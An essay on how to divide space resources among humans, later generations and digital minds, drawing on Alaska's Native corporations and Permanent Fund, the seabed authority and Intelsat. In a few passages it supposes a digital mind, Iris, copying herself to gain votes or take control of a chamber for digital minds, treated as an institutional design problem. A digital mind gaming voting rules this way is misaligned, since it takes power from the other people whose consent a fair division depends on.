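In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom explain why humans and digital minds might both accept a very unequal division. They consider "super-beneficiaries", beings who could get far more well-being from the same resources than any human could. A digital mind might qualify because it is cheap to run, for instance, or can feel greater pleasure than a human brain allows. They then compare three policies:

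- Under policy A, humans get all the resources.
- Under policy B, the super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Under policy C, the super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would prefer B, but would find C about 99.99% as good. From an ordinary human point of view, A may be best, but C could be at least 90% as desirable because humans would still be enormously rich. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that it makes sense to accept lower chances of A and B in return for a higher chance of C. Their reasons include uncertainty about which moral view is right, respect for differing views, and the practical need for bargaining between parties who could otherwise fight.

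Suppose the alternative to C is a contest that ends in either A or B, and each side values losing at zero. Humans who value C at 90% of A should accept C unless their chance of winning is above 90%. The other side should accept it unless its chance is above 99.99%. If the two sides are evenly matched, each has about a 50% chance of winning, far below either threshold, so both have a very strong reason to accept C.

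The bargaining argument for C is weaker when the decision is most likely to come up. The first people to divide space may have complete control of their digital minds, and if they are 95% sure of keeping it, bargaining alone gives them no reason to accept C. They would accept it only if they had moral doubts or thought their control might not last.

The calculation also depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If lifespans grow in proportion to resources, as the critic of *AI 2040* expects, and each extra year is worth as much as the last, C is worth only a ten-thousandth of A to humans. They should then give up C for any gamble that offers more than a one in 10,000 chance of A. Few people seem to value their lives this way. Most would not risk five million stars for a one in 5,000 chance of 50 billion. They might still resent a neighbour who lived 1,000 times as long only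 because he had owned more stock in 2040.

Policy C leaves humans with one part in 10,000, so they could hardly defend it by force, and in time they might be a tiny minority of voters. The small size of their share offers some protection, because the super-beneficiaries would gain only 0.01% by taking it, which may not be worth the trouble or the damage to their reputation for keeping agreements. Taking a reserve of 10% would gain them 1,000 times as much. But humans may also control resources that matter for some other reason, such as the solar system, and then the small size of their share would protect them less.

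### How large a claim should be

Goldstein and Salib favour medium-sized property claims over an equal division, on economic grounds. The group's 100 star systems illustrate why size might matter. If all 1,020 claimants received equal shares, each would own about a tenth of a system. About ten owners would have to agree before anyone could build around a star, and any of them could hold out for more money. If one person owned all 100 systems, that owner would need no one else's agreement but would also have no competitors, so settlers who disliked the terms could not move to another owner's system. Twenty claims of five systems each would avoid both problems.

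Goldstein and Salib expect markets to keep aggregating information, allocating goods efficiently and encouraging innovation in the far future. These functions all seem to need a fair number of owners who can each act on their own judgement. That is a reason to prefer estates of a certain size, but it doesn't show who should own them. For example, the 1,020 claimants could hold equal shares in twenty companies that each managed five systems. This would separate ownership from management, as in large firms today, although the shareholders would need some way to monitor managers who might be light years away.

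If the whole cosmic endowment were divided equally among people now alive, each person would get 50 billion stars. Shares that size seem more likely to be too large for one owner than too small. Fragmentation would become a problem only if vast numbers of digital minds or later generations also had claims.

Goldstein and Salib also expect democratic institutions to be able to commit to peaceful redistribution, so in their view the first owners need not keep everything forever. This partly answers the critic of *AI 2040*. But redistribution requires the owners and the people without property to live under the same government, and an owner could avoid a tax by living 1,000 light years from the people who voted for it.

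### Waiting before dividing

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends delaying decisions about space governance to put off events that might commit civilisation to one path. For the same reason, it suggests making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

People would lose very little by waiting, as long as everyone waited. The distance that light leaving Earth can ever cover shrinks by about one light year each year, so on Ord's figure, a century's delay would lose roughly one part in 55 million of the reachable volume. By then the group's two children would be old enough to vote, and people might know much more about whether digital minds feel anything. Forethought also suggests holding back probes until people have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits and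 the dangers are clearer.

A delay would do more harm if somebody did not wait. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that one country or company could seize unowned resources inside the solar system and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority, perhaps with a billion times as much energy. Further out, rivals might race to claim galaxies and burn much of what they reached to launch faster probes. A delay would have to ban using the resources as well as owning them, because otherwise the first user would own them in practice.

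Somebody would have to enforce that ban. Goldstein and Salib argue that the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity settle its values before taking irreversible steps, sounds liberal in the abstract but may become illiberal in practice. A body that can stop every launch for a century has great power over everyone who wants to leave. That is a good reason to keep that body's scope narrow, but not obviously a reason to prefer a hasty division, which would need enforcement for much longer.

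People can also prepare during the delay. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls for early work on the rights of digital beings and on a legal framework for property claims in space. Drafts would let future voters compare several worked-out plans without committing anyone to a division.

A temporary arrangement needs an end date that its beneficiaries can't postpone on their own. Suppose the ten adults license themselves to use the nearest star system for 20 years, and only they can vote on renewal. By the end of the term they will be used to the income and will probably renew. If the licence instead lapses unless a majority of everyone then alive votes to renew it, including the two grown children and anyone born since, the adults would have to persuade people who had received nothing from the first licence.

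## Alaska: an endowment in which votes and shares came apart

Alaska Natives, the state's Indigenous peoples, received a large endowment of land and money in 1971, when Congress ended their land claims. These first owners were allowed to vote on whether people born later could join them. The state also pays its residents a yearly sum from oil wealth, but chooses recipients on quite different grounds. Both schemes have members who own a share but cannot vote.

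### Land claims turned into stock

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act transferred about 44 million acres, more than a tenth of the state, and $962.5 million. The Treasury provided $462.5 million of the money and revenue sharing provided $500 million, according to the current text of the act in the U.S. Code's *Title 43—Public Lands*. Congress gave nearly all of the land and money to new companies rather than to tribes or individuals. The act divided Alaska into twelve regions, each with a for-profit corporation, and set up smaller village corporations within them. Every Native who enrolled in a region received 100 shares in its corporation.

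Stock normally carries a vote for the directors and a right to dividends, so the original members had both. To enroll, a person needed at least one-quarter Native ancestry (a rule known as blood quantum) and had to be alive on 18 December 1971, the day the act became law. *A Tradition*, in Alaska Business, gives the latest permitted time of birth as 11:59 p.m. that day. A child born the next morning received no shares, even if an older sibling had received 100.

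Congress drew the regions on something like the affinity principle, grouping Natives with a common heritage and common interests. If two Native associations disagreed about a border, they would choose arbitrators to settle it. Natives living outside Alaska could have a thirteenth region if a majority of the eligible adults among them wanted one. Congress avoided Whelan's regress by specifying the electorate for that vote in the act.

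Some regions had far more timber and minerals than others. The act therefore requires each regional corporation to put 70% of its revenue from these resources into a pool, which the twelve corporations divide according to how many Natives enrolled in each region. If there were only two regions, with equal enrollment, and one earned $10 million from a mine while the other earned nothing, the first would end up with $6.5 million and the second with $3.5 million. People could use a similar rule to divide star systems without knowing in advance what each one was worth.

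### Born after the deadline

People born later could become members only if a relative left or gave them stock. Alaska Public Media (2021) describes one of them, Gatten, in the northern town of Utqiagvik. His ten shares, inherited from his mother, gave him a tenth of an original member's votes. The village corporation offered its original shareholders lots for homes, but he didn't qualify. He had also inherited two lots without road access, and when he tried to exchange one, the only accessible lots on offer were beside the sewage lagoon.

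Sullivan, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, describes another later-born Native, Ayyu Qassataq, who gained a vote when her mother gave her a few shares. Such gifts make more family members shareholders without creating new stock. A mother who gives half her shares to one daughter halves her own vote, and a second daughter may still have no vote.

The law allows a corporation to pay for the health, education or welfare of its shareholders' immediate families, even if those relatives own no stock, provided they are Natives or descendants of Natives. A shareholder's child might get a scholarship but have no vote in electing the directors who fund it, and no right to complain if the directors stop funding it.

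### Leaving the choice to the existing members

The U.S. Congress's *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988), which corporations often call the 1991 amendment, let each corporation issue up to 100 new shares to every Native born after the 1971 deadline. Shareholders were to decide "whether Natives born after December 18, 1971, should participate in the settlement". Congress said it was expressing no opinion on how shareholders should balance individual and communal rights.

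Under the 1988 law, a proposal to admit later-born Natives needed a majority of the corporation's total voting power, so anyone who didn't vote in effect voted against it. Shareholders with a quarter of the voting power could petition to force a vote even if the directors opposed holding one. A later-born Native without stock could neither sign the petition nor vote, although the decision was about her.

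The 1988 law already let existing members issue stock that the corporation cancels when its owner dies. Later amendments have let them admit descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry since 1992 and, since 2008, issue stock with limited votes or none and bar its owner from giving it away.

### Stock that holders cannot sell

Original shareholders cannot sell their stock or use it as security for a loan, and their creditors cannot seize it. Congress first meant these limits to last about twenty years, after which anyone could have bought the shares. The 1988 law instead keeps the limits in place at most corporations until shareholders vote to remove them.

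The limits prevent a mining company from buying control of a region from its poorest residents. But they also prevent a shareholder who needs money for an operation from selling or borrowing against her shares, even if she owns nothing else of value. In 1995 Congress made an exception for Cook Inlet Region, the corporation for the area around Anchorage, which may buy back stock if its shareholders approve. It must offer everyone the same terms, and directors, officers and their immediate families cannot sell in the buyback, which makes it harder for insiders to set a high price and then sell to the company themselves. A system of sellable claims to space would need a similar rule.

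Stock can still pass to outsiders by inheritance. If a Native woman leaves her 100 shares to a husband who is neither a Native nor a Native's descendant, he receives the dividends but cannot vote. If he later gives the stock to their daughter, it carries votes again. A corporation may also adopt a rule allowing it to buy the stock at fair value from an outsider who inherits it without a will, unless he gives it to an eligible relative within 60 days. The law counts a child adopted by a Native as a descendant, so someone without Native ancestry can qualify through family ties.

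The husband cannot remove directors who treat him badly, but he has some protection if voting shareholders own the same kind of stock, because they cannot easily cut his dividend without cutting their own. If the group with 100 star systems denied its digital minds votes, it could protect them in the same way by giving them shares in a common fund from which the adults also drew their income. If the digital minds were given their own star systems instead, the adults could more easily tax those systems or take them away.

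### How the members voted

By 2024, six of the twelve regional corporations, including Sealaska in the southeast and Calista in the southwest, had issued new shares to descendants (Bristol Bay Native Corporation, 2024). Three more voted to do so in October 2025, bringing the total to nine. Village corporations were slower. Alaska Public Media found that only about a dozen of the roughly 200 regional and village corporations had issued new shares by 2021.

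| Corporation | Vote | Result | Shares for each new descendant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealaska | June 2022, to drop the one-quarter ancestry rule | 57% to 40% | 100, for life |
| Bristol Bay | 4 October 2025, to admit descendants | About 86% in favour | 20, for life |
| Bering Straits | 4 October 2025, to admit descendants | Passed | 50, with votes |
| Chugach | 11 October 2025, to admit descendants | Passed | 50, from 2027 |

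Sealaska had offered descendants a separate class of stock since 2007, according to Native News Online, but kept the ancestry rule until 2022. Dropping it made about 15,000 more people eligible, according to the Juneau Empire's *Sealaska Corp drops blood quantum requirement*. Angela Michaud, a member of Sealaska's board, was the first to enroll. Juneau public radio station KTOO (2022) reported that her grandmother had given her one share and that the vote brought her 100 more.

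Bristol Bay has the most detailed record of what members thought. In 1984, 27% of those surveyed supported opening enrollment. Support rose to 47% in 1994 and 69% in 2014, though in 2014 half said their support depended on keeping their own benefits, especially dividends. A 2024 poll found 72% in favour, but it included descendants of original shareholders as well as the original shareholders, so it is not a clean measure of members' generosity.

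The membership had also changed. In KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025), chief executive Jason Metrokin says the corporation began with about 5,500 shareholders and now has about 12,000. By 2024, some 60% of shareholders had received their stock by gift or inheritance. Many of them probably had siblings or cousins who had received none, so some of the rise in support may have come from new voters rather than from original members changing their minds.

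Metrokin expected that roughly 12,000 descendants might qualify, about as many as already held stock. In early surveys, members had worried that new shares would reduce the value of their own shares and votes. The limit of 20 shares for each newcomer largely addresses that worry. The original 5,500 members received about 550,000 shares in total. If all 12,000 descendants enroll, they will receive 240,000 shares, making them about half of the members with about 30% of the stock. With 100 shares each, they would have held 69%.

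Dividends are harder to protect. If every share were paid equally, total payments would have to rise by about 44% for existing members to lose nothing. Bristol Bay hopes to avoid any loss by growing its business. Bering Straits Native Corporation's *Shareholder Resolution* told members more bluntly that each share might earn less, although the corporation would offset some of the increase in shares by canceling newcomers' shares when they die. Chugach's *Opening the Rolls* promises elders among the original shareholders 50 extra shares in 2037.

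The life shares can't be inherited. When a Bristol Bay descendant dies, her 20 shares go back to the corporation, which can issue them to other descendants. A person's chance of joining therefore doesn't depend on whether a relative left her shares in a will. This is a small working example of returning shares to a common pool so that people born later can have them.

These votes overstate members' willingness to admit others, because directors tended to wait until surveys showed that a proposal would pass. Bering Straits Native Corporation set up a committee on the question in 2012 and held a vote 13 years later, once the proposal had what its *Historical Spotlight* (2025) calls overwhelming support. Corporations whose members would have refused may never have held a vote.

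Turnout matters too. Metrokin said that roughly 60% took part in Bristol Bay's vote, where the resolution needed a quorum of only a third. If 86% of that 60% voted yes, they cast about 52% of all the votes that could have been cast, which would barely have met the standard in the 1988 law. Bristol Bay Native Corporation's *Highlights 2025 BBNC Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2025) records that the corporation offered cash prizes for voting, regardless of how anyone voted.

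Newcomers can gain influence once they are admitted. In June 2025, Calista's shareholders elected Chris Kolerok, who was born after the act, to the board seat he had been filling temporarily, according to Calista Corporation's *Record percentage of Shareholders voted online* (2025).

### A dividend for residents

Alaska's constitution requires the state to put at least a quarter of its mineral income into the Permanent Fund. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal, which gives later residents some protection from present ones. Part of the earnings pays for an equal yearly dividend to each eligible resident.

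People qualify by residence, whatever their ancestry. An applicant must have lived in Alaska for the whole previous calendar year and intend to stay indefinitely. Other rules cover long absences and criminal convictions. Children qualify too, and a parent usually applies for them. Non-citizens who are permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum qualify, but those in the country temporarily or without legal status do not.

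The dividend for 2026 is $1,200, including a $200 energy relief payment, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Since 2017 the legislature has set the amount in its budget negotiations, as the Petersburg Pilot explained in *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024). The governor proposed about $3,900 for 2025, but lawmakers approved $1,000, which KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) calls the smallest ever after inflation.

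A larger dividend leaves less for other state spending. The Juneau Empire, in *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), puts that year's cost at $685.3 million and reports that the fund pays for 50–60% of state operations. It adds that lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years since 2020. The increase for 2026, an election year, fits that pattern only because of the energy payment.

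Children have a stake in both sides of this trade. Fortune (2025) describes a mother who expected her dividend and her two sons' to cover a $2,600 bill and leave some money for the boys. If the legislature doubled a $1,000 dividend, this family would gain $3,000, but the boys might lose more if the money came from their school's budget. Their mother has to weigh this for them, and she has only one vote. Like the husband who inherits stock, the boys cannot vote but receive the same payment as people who can.

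### Why long-time residents do not get more

The first plan for the dividend was much less equal. In 1980 the legislature decided to pay each adult one unit for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Dimond, dissenting in the Alaska Supreme Court case *Williams v. Zobel*, observed that one resident would get $1,050 that year and another $50, only because the first had lived in Alaska twenty years longer.

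Patricia and Ronald Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued the state. They won in the trial court and lost in the Alaska Supreme Court, then won again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). The state offered three reasons for paying long-time residents more:

- It would give people a financial incentive to move to Alaska and stay.
- It would encourage prudent management of the fund.
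- It would reward residents for their past contributions.

The U.S. Supreme Court found that the first two purposes did not justify the distinctions. A payment created in 1980 could not have influenced anyone's decision to live in Alaska in 1965. The Court also held that rewarding citizens for past contributions was not a legitimate state purpose. If it were, the Court warned, states could ration other rights and services by length of residence, dividing citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes." The plan failed even the lenient test Alaska had asked for, which required only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

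The Zobels could vote in Alaska, but the legislature still gave them a small share. They won because a court outside the state could overrule the legislature. People who reached a star system late might have no such court to appeal to.

Alaska could not favour residents who had arrived earlier, but Congress could favour Natives born earlier, because the two cases come under different law. *Zobel* applied the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to a state, while Congress passed the 1988 amendments under its power over Indian affairs. The settlement also compensated people for land claims they were giving up, whereas the oil money belonged to the state. But the fact that the settlement was compensation does not fully justify the deadline. The claims had belonged to whole communities for generations, so a child born in 1972 also lost something she might otherwise have inherited.

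Nobody on Earth has an ancestral claim to a distant galaxy, so in this respect the cosmic endowment is more like the oil. A rule that gave the earliest settlers or investors larger shares for past contributions would have the same weakness as Alaska's first plan.

### Four positions

The two schemes provide real examples of each part of the voice and share table. Someone who moved to Alaska in March 2026 is a voter without a share. She could vote that November, but her first dividend would come in 2028, because 2027 would be her first full calendar year of residence.

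| | Receives a share | Receives no share |
|---|---|---|
| Has a voice | An original Native shareholder, or an adult citizen who qualifies for the dividend | A citizen who has recently moved to Alaska |
| Has no voice | A child or permanent resident with a dividend, or an outside heir with settlement stock | A later-born descendant to whom nobody has given or left stock |

The last person has neither a voice nor a share in the Native corporation, but if she is an adult citizen living in Alaska, she can vote for the state legislature and collect the state dividend. She can also vote for members of Congress, which wrote the settlement and has amended it several times. Exclusion from the corporation deprives her of part of what her family once held, but she can still rely on schools, courts and her vote. A digital mind excluded from the only body that allocates energy might have nothing else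 to rely on.

Bristol Bay's members also knew the people they were voting to admit, many of whom were their own children and grandchildren. The closest parallel in the group with 100 star systems would be the ten adults admitting their two children. Bristol Bay's vote is much weaker evidence that the adults would admit the five digital minds, or strangers born in another settlement.

The comparison is also limited because future people in the group outnumber the 20 existing members by fifty to one, while Bristol Bay expected only to double its membership. Bristol Bay could keep most of the votes with existing members by giving newcomers 20 shares instead of 100. At fifty to one, it would have to admit 600,000 people, who would hold about 96% of the stock even with 20 shares each. Existing members could then keep control only by giving newcomers stock without votes, which the law already allows.

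## Bodies whose members are states: the seabed authority and Intelsat

Individual people hold the shares in Alaska's Native corporations. Under treaties about resources beyond national borders, the members are usually states. A person belongs only through her state, which casts the vote and collects any money. Early talks about dividing space will probably take this form, since states already have treaties on the subject and can sign new ones.

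### What space law says about membership

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids the "national appropriation" of space and celestial bodies, and requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. The Space Review's *Space mining* describes how states disagree about what these two rules mean. The United States holds that a company may keep what it mines as long as no state claims sovereignty over the site. Belgium wants guarantees that all states will share the profits. A UN working group has been discussing the legal questions since 2021.

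The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and its parties promise to set up a mining regime when mining is about to become feasible. That regime would have to share the benefits fairly, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. But fewer than twenty states have joined, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. The agreement also covers only the solar system, so it would not apply to a distant galaxy even if every state joined.

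Neither treaty creates a body that divides resources. Every country is supposed to benefit from space, but no country has a vote on how, or a definite share it could demand. Norway and Austria therefore suggest that the working group look at the International Seabed Authority, which already governs minerals outside every state's territory.

### The seabed authority's Assembly and Council

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea created the International Seabed Authority to control mining on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. This seabed covers about 54% of the area of the world's oceans, according to Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026). The convention calls the minerals there the common heritage of mankind. The Authority has about 170 members, nearly all of them states, and each has one vote in its Assembly.

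Most detailed decisions go through a Council of 36 states, which the Assembly elects in five groups:

- four of the largest consumers or importers of the minerals
- four of the largest investors in seabed mining
- four major exporters of the same minerals
- six developing states with special interests, such as landlocked or island states
- eighteen states that balance the regions of the world

The Council tries to reach consensus. If it can't, most important decisions need two thirds of the states voting, and a majority in any one "chamber" can block them. Each of the four-member groups is a chamber, and the developing states in the other two groups together form another. Three large investors can therefore stop a decision that the other 33 members support. This roughly follows Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea of power in proportion to stakes, except that the extra power only lets a group block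 decisions.

When the Authority's technical commission recommends approving a company's mining plan, the plan goes ahead unless two thirds of the Council, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If two of the four large investors vote for the plan, the rest of the Council cannot stop it.

The rules for sharing revenue are harder to pass because the Council must recommend them by consensus, so one formal objection can block them. The Assembly then approves the rules or sends them back, as the International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining* explains. A majority of states in the Assembly can therefore reject the Council's rules but can't replace them with its own.

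Observers, including the United States and environmental groups such as Greenpeace, can attend meetings and may get a chance to speak, but they have no vote. They can ask for consideration, though doing so costs money. The International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026) notes that voluntary funding for civil society groups to report on the meetings has fallen.

Poor states can also struggle to use their votes. A fund that helps experts from developing countries attend two of the Authority's committees was overdrawn by $115,418 in June 2026. Under the convention, a state loses its vote once its unpaid contributions reach the amount due for the previous two years, unless the Assembly finds that the cause was beyond the state's control. Forty-nine members are at least two years behind. Kyrgyzstan's contribution for 2026 is $1,061, so some states could lose their equal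 vote on how half the seabed is governed because they owe about $2,000.

### Three formulas for sharing the money

Any royalties from mining would first pay the Authority's running costs. Some of the money would then go to developing countries whose mining exports suffered because seabed minerals had lowered prices, which is a form of the compensation Goodin proposed. The Authority would share out the rest.

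The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) presents formulas based on population and income. Let P be a country's percentage of the members' total population, and let w be the average income per head across the members divided by the country's own income per head, so that w is larger for poorer countries.

- The original formula makes each country's share proportional to P × w.
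- The geometric mean formula makes it proportional to the square root of P × w.
- The third formula is the original one with a minimum and a maximum share.

If two countries have the same income per head but one has 100 times as many people, the original formula gives the larger country 100 times as much money, while the geometric mean gives it ten times as much. India, with 20.51% of the members' population, would receive 27.72% of the money under the original formula but 7.23% under the geometric mean. The Authority could also favour poor countries more strongly by squaring w, but it found that this would leave more states worse off than better off.

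The International Seabed Authority favours the geometric mean because it produced the least inequality among member states, but the result looks different for individuals. Suppose the Authority has $500 million to share among states that include India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Tuvalu, a Pacific island state with about 10,000.

| Rule | Payment per person in India | Payment per person in Tuvalu |
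|---|---|---|
| Equal payment to everyone in a member state | 7 cents | 7 cents |
| Original formula | 10 cents | 3 cents |
| Geometric mean | 3 cents | $6.25 |

Under the original formula, people in India get more than people in Tuvalu because they are poorer on average. Under the geometric mean, the formula that looks most equal between states, each person in Tuvalu gets about 240 times as much as each person in India, although Tuvalu's income per head is nearly three times India's.

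The geometric mean also rewards countries for splitting up. If a country divides into four equal parts with the same income per head, each part gets half of the country's former share, so together they receive twice as much. Under the original formula they would gain nothing. States don't break up to collect seabed royalties, but a settlement in space could easily register itself as four states. It would also gain three votes in an assembly like the Authority's, much as Iris gained votes by copying herself.

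In his foreword to the Authority's longer study of these formulas, Michael Lodge, then secretary-general, suggested that the approach could also be used to share celestial resources. If it were, the choice of formula would matter far more than it does for a few cents of royalties.

The Authority might not pay governments directly. In July 2026 its Finance Committee considered a consultant's plan for a Common Heritage Fund and discussed whether the fund should distribute money directly or indirectly, and whether to attach conditions. An earlier proposal, the Seabed Sustainability Fund, would have invested in research and other public goods and limited withdrawals from its capital. Like Alaska's Permanent Fund, it could then have kept spending after the minerals ran out.

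### Mining without the Authority

The Authority has never approved a contract for commercial mining, so there is no mining revenue to share yet (Greenpeace 2026). In a study for Greenpeace, the lawyer Harvey Mpoto Bombaka and the economist Ben Tippet conclude that the proposed formulas would give developing countries only token payments. Greenpeace campaigns against seabed mining, but the Authority's own model partly supports this conclusion, showing very small payments to many countries in the early years.

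The United States, which never joined the convention, has begun to bypass the Authority. It has its own law for licensing American companies to mine in international waters, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under that law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes the applications and legal disputes that followed.

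The leading applicant is the American subsidiary of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor* reports that its application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from about 25,000 in its first application of April 2025. Conservation groups sued in September 2026 over the government's certification of the firm's exploration application. One plaintiff, the Center for Biological Diversity, says officials withheld documents the public needed to comment. In November the company said it expected a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

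If the firm gets its permit and starts mining, it will be selling minerals whose revenue the Authority's members have debated how to share. A company that dislikes one state's rules can look for a state with different ones. The same could happen in space, where a launch would be harder to undo.

The danger also weakens the case for requiring consensus. A single objection can protect a minority by blocking an unfair formula, but until there is an agreement, the resources go to whoever can reach them.

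### Votes for those who used the satellites

The United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964, and it set up the global system of communications satellites. Unlike the seabed authority, Intelsat based members' votes on how much they were likely to use the system, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic (Forethought, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, 2025). Members also invested capital, paid for the service and received a return on their investment.

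The United States made the most international calls, and the founders also counted domestic calls over distances of more than 2,000 kilometres, such as those to Hawaii. New members could join, but together they could never hold more than 17% of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room.

| Members | Votes in 1964 | Votes if new members reached 17% |
|---|---|---|
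| United States | 61% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | None | 17% |

Forethought gives the original American share as 60.1% and says the Americans were guaranteed 50.5%. But a share of 60.1% would have fallen to 49.9%, so the table uses 61%, which fits the guarantee.

The United States held a majority of the votes, but the most important decisions needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If talks on contracts, launches or the budget were still deadlocked after 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5%, and the Europeans could no longer block the decision by themselves. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

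These terms were temporary, and the Americans accepted that they would have to renegotiate them. Under the permanent agreement of 1973, they could hold no more than 40% of the votes, however much they used the system. The agreement also added an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside the bodies with weighted votes. But by then Intelsat had chosen its type of satellite and covered the world.

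Forethought thinks the United States was willing to give up later influence because the early decisions mattered most. A state with an early lead in space might also offer to give up later influence, but other states should be more careful about accepting, because a larger vote might be worth little once the first launches had settled who owned what.

The American government also decided who would take part in the first talks. It excluded developing countries and the UN, partly because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Founders usually avoid Whelan's regress by choosing the participants themselves.

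### Separating votes from benefits

| | Seabed authority | Intelsat under its first agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for membership | Each state stands for part of humanity | Each state invests in the satellites and uses them |
| Votes | One each in the Assembly, with vetoes for some groups in the Council | In proportion to expected use |
| Benefits | By population and income, if members adopt a formula | Satellite service and a return on capital |

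The seabed regime separates a state's votes from its benefits. India and Tuvalu have one vote each but could receive very different sums. Intelsat tied the two together, since a country that used the satellites more had more votes and usually more money invested.

Tying them gave the strongest country a reason to join. The United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it shared the technology and the decisions because it wanted other countries to use an American-led system. It has stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention, which offers it one vote in the Assembly and a formula that would favour poorer countries.

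But Intelsat's rule suits satellites better than stars. An extra telephone call brought in revenue and barely limited anyone else's calls, whereas burning a star's fuel leaves less for everyone. If the group with 100 star systems gave votes according to energy use, Ana could gain votes by wasting energy, and people who didn't yet have a star would have no vote on whether they got one.

Countries with few votes still gained something from Intelsat. Its rules required it to charge every country the same prices, so when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor ones paid less too. (Competition was also one reason rich members lost interest and privatised Intelsat in 2001.) A digital mind without a vote would be safer in the same way if it paid the same price for energy as the adults.

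The philosopher James Schwartz has suggested giving states transferable mining rights in space, extending the way an international body regulates satellite orbits. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, prefers the seabed model because such rights might become national appropriation under another name. Transferable rights also carry the danger that sellable tickets create for individuals, and they add another, because a government could sell a whole country's claim to pay this year's debts, including the portions of citizens who would have kept theirs.

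### How much one person's vote weighs

One vote per state treats governments equally, but India has about 140,000 times as many people as Tuvalu. If each country's vote is divided equally among its people, one person in Tuvalu has the same share of a vote as about 140,000 people in India combined. India and China together have nearly 42% of the population of the Authority's members and about 1% of the votes in its Assembly.

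The gap is smaller if we measure influence by how likely one voter is to tip the result in her own country, as the geneticist Lionel Penrose did in 1946. If everyone votes at random, this chance falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so a person in Tuvalu has about 370 times the influence of a person in India. People don't actually vote at random, and many have no real vote at home, so even this figure is only a guide.

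Giving votes to states can also make an agreement look more widely supported than it is. Suppose six of the ten adults belong to one state and four to another, and each government follows the majority of its adult citizens. Both states vote to divide all 100 systems between themselves. The treaty is unanimous, but it needs the support of only four adults in the first state and three in the second. Seven of the group's 20 existing members can therefore allocate every system without consulting the digital minds or the dogs.

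### Those without a state to sign for them

The International Seabed Authority reasons that the members entitled to benefit "collectively represent humanity", but they don't quite represent even all living people. Millions are stateless, and more than 300 million live in the United States, which is not a member. The formulas count only the population of member states, so they assign nothing to Americans and make no separate provision for stateless people. The convention requires the Authority to consider peoples who have not attained independence, but this gives them no vote.

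Belonging to a state may not help much either. Guam and American Samoa are American territories whose residents cannot vote for president. The federal government plans to lease seabed near both, on the American continental shelf, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Legal 500 reports that the governor of American Samoa opposed mining there as premature, while Guam banned it within three miles of the shore, the farthest its own laws apply.

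A state's consent can reasonably stand for its citizens' when they can remove the government and the decision can later be changed. Song's case for the state depends on people having this link to a representative, and stateless people lack it. They would need either a state to accept them or their own seat, filled by representatives they choose.

One advantage of states as representatives of future people is that they outlive their citizens. People born later in India, for example, will inherit its seat and can use it if anything is left to decide. But this doesn't help people born in a settlement that no state on Earth represents, or in one whose government on Earth is 1,000 light years away.

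Animals have no such prospect. A government could instruct its delegate to protect J-pod's waters, but the orcas cannot remove the government if it fails to do so. In a body of states, Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposal for wild animals would give the animals' guardians a seat or a veto. If the animals' only advocates are observers, they can speak, but the member states can ignore them.

For digital minds, representation by states could be worse than none. Suppose a country of ten million people runs ten million digital minds, counts them as residents and leaves all income with the humans. If its total income stays the same, its population doubles and its income per head halves. Under the original seabed formula, P and w both double, so the country's share rises about fourfold. Under the geometric mean it doubles. The digital minds would have increased the country's share without receiving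 any of it or having a vote. Similarly, the United States once counted three fifths of its enslaved population when allocating seats in Congress among the states. A formula for space would have to exclude any resident to whom the state denies political rights, because otherwise it would pay states to create more such residents.

A different remedy, modeled on the seabed Council's chambers, would be for a body of states to add one chamber for digital minds and another for the guardians of animals and future people. Each could block a division but not pass one. A chamber's power would not depend on how many beings it represented, so 1,000 future people could not outvote everyone else, and Iris could not enlarge her side's veto by copying herself. She could still take control of the digital chamber, unless copies had to share a vote in its elections. Each new veto would also make it harder to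 reach agreement before somebody launched without permission.
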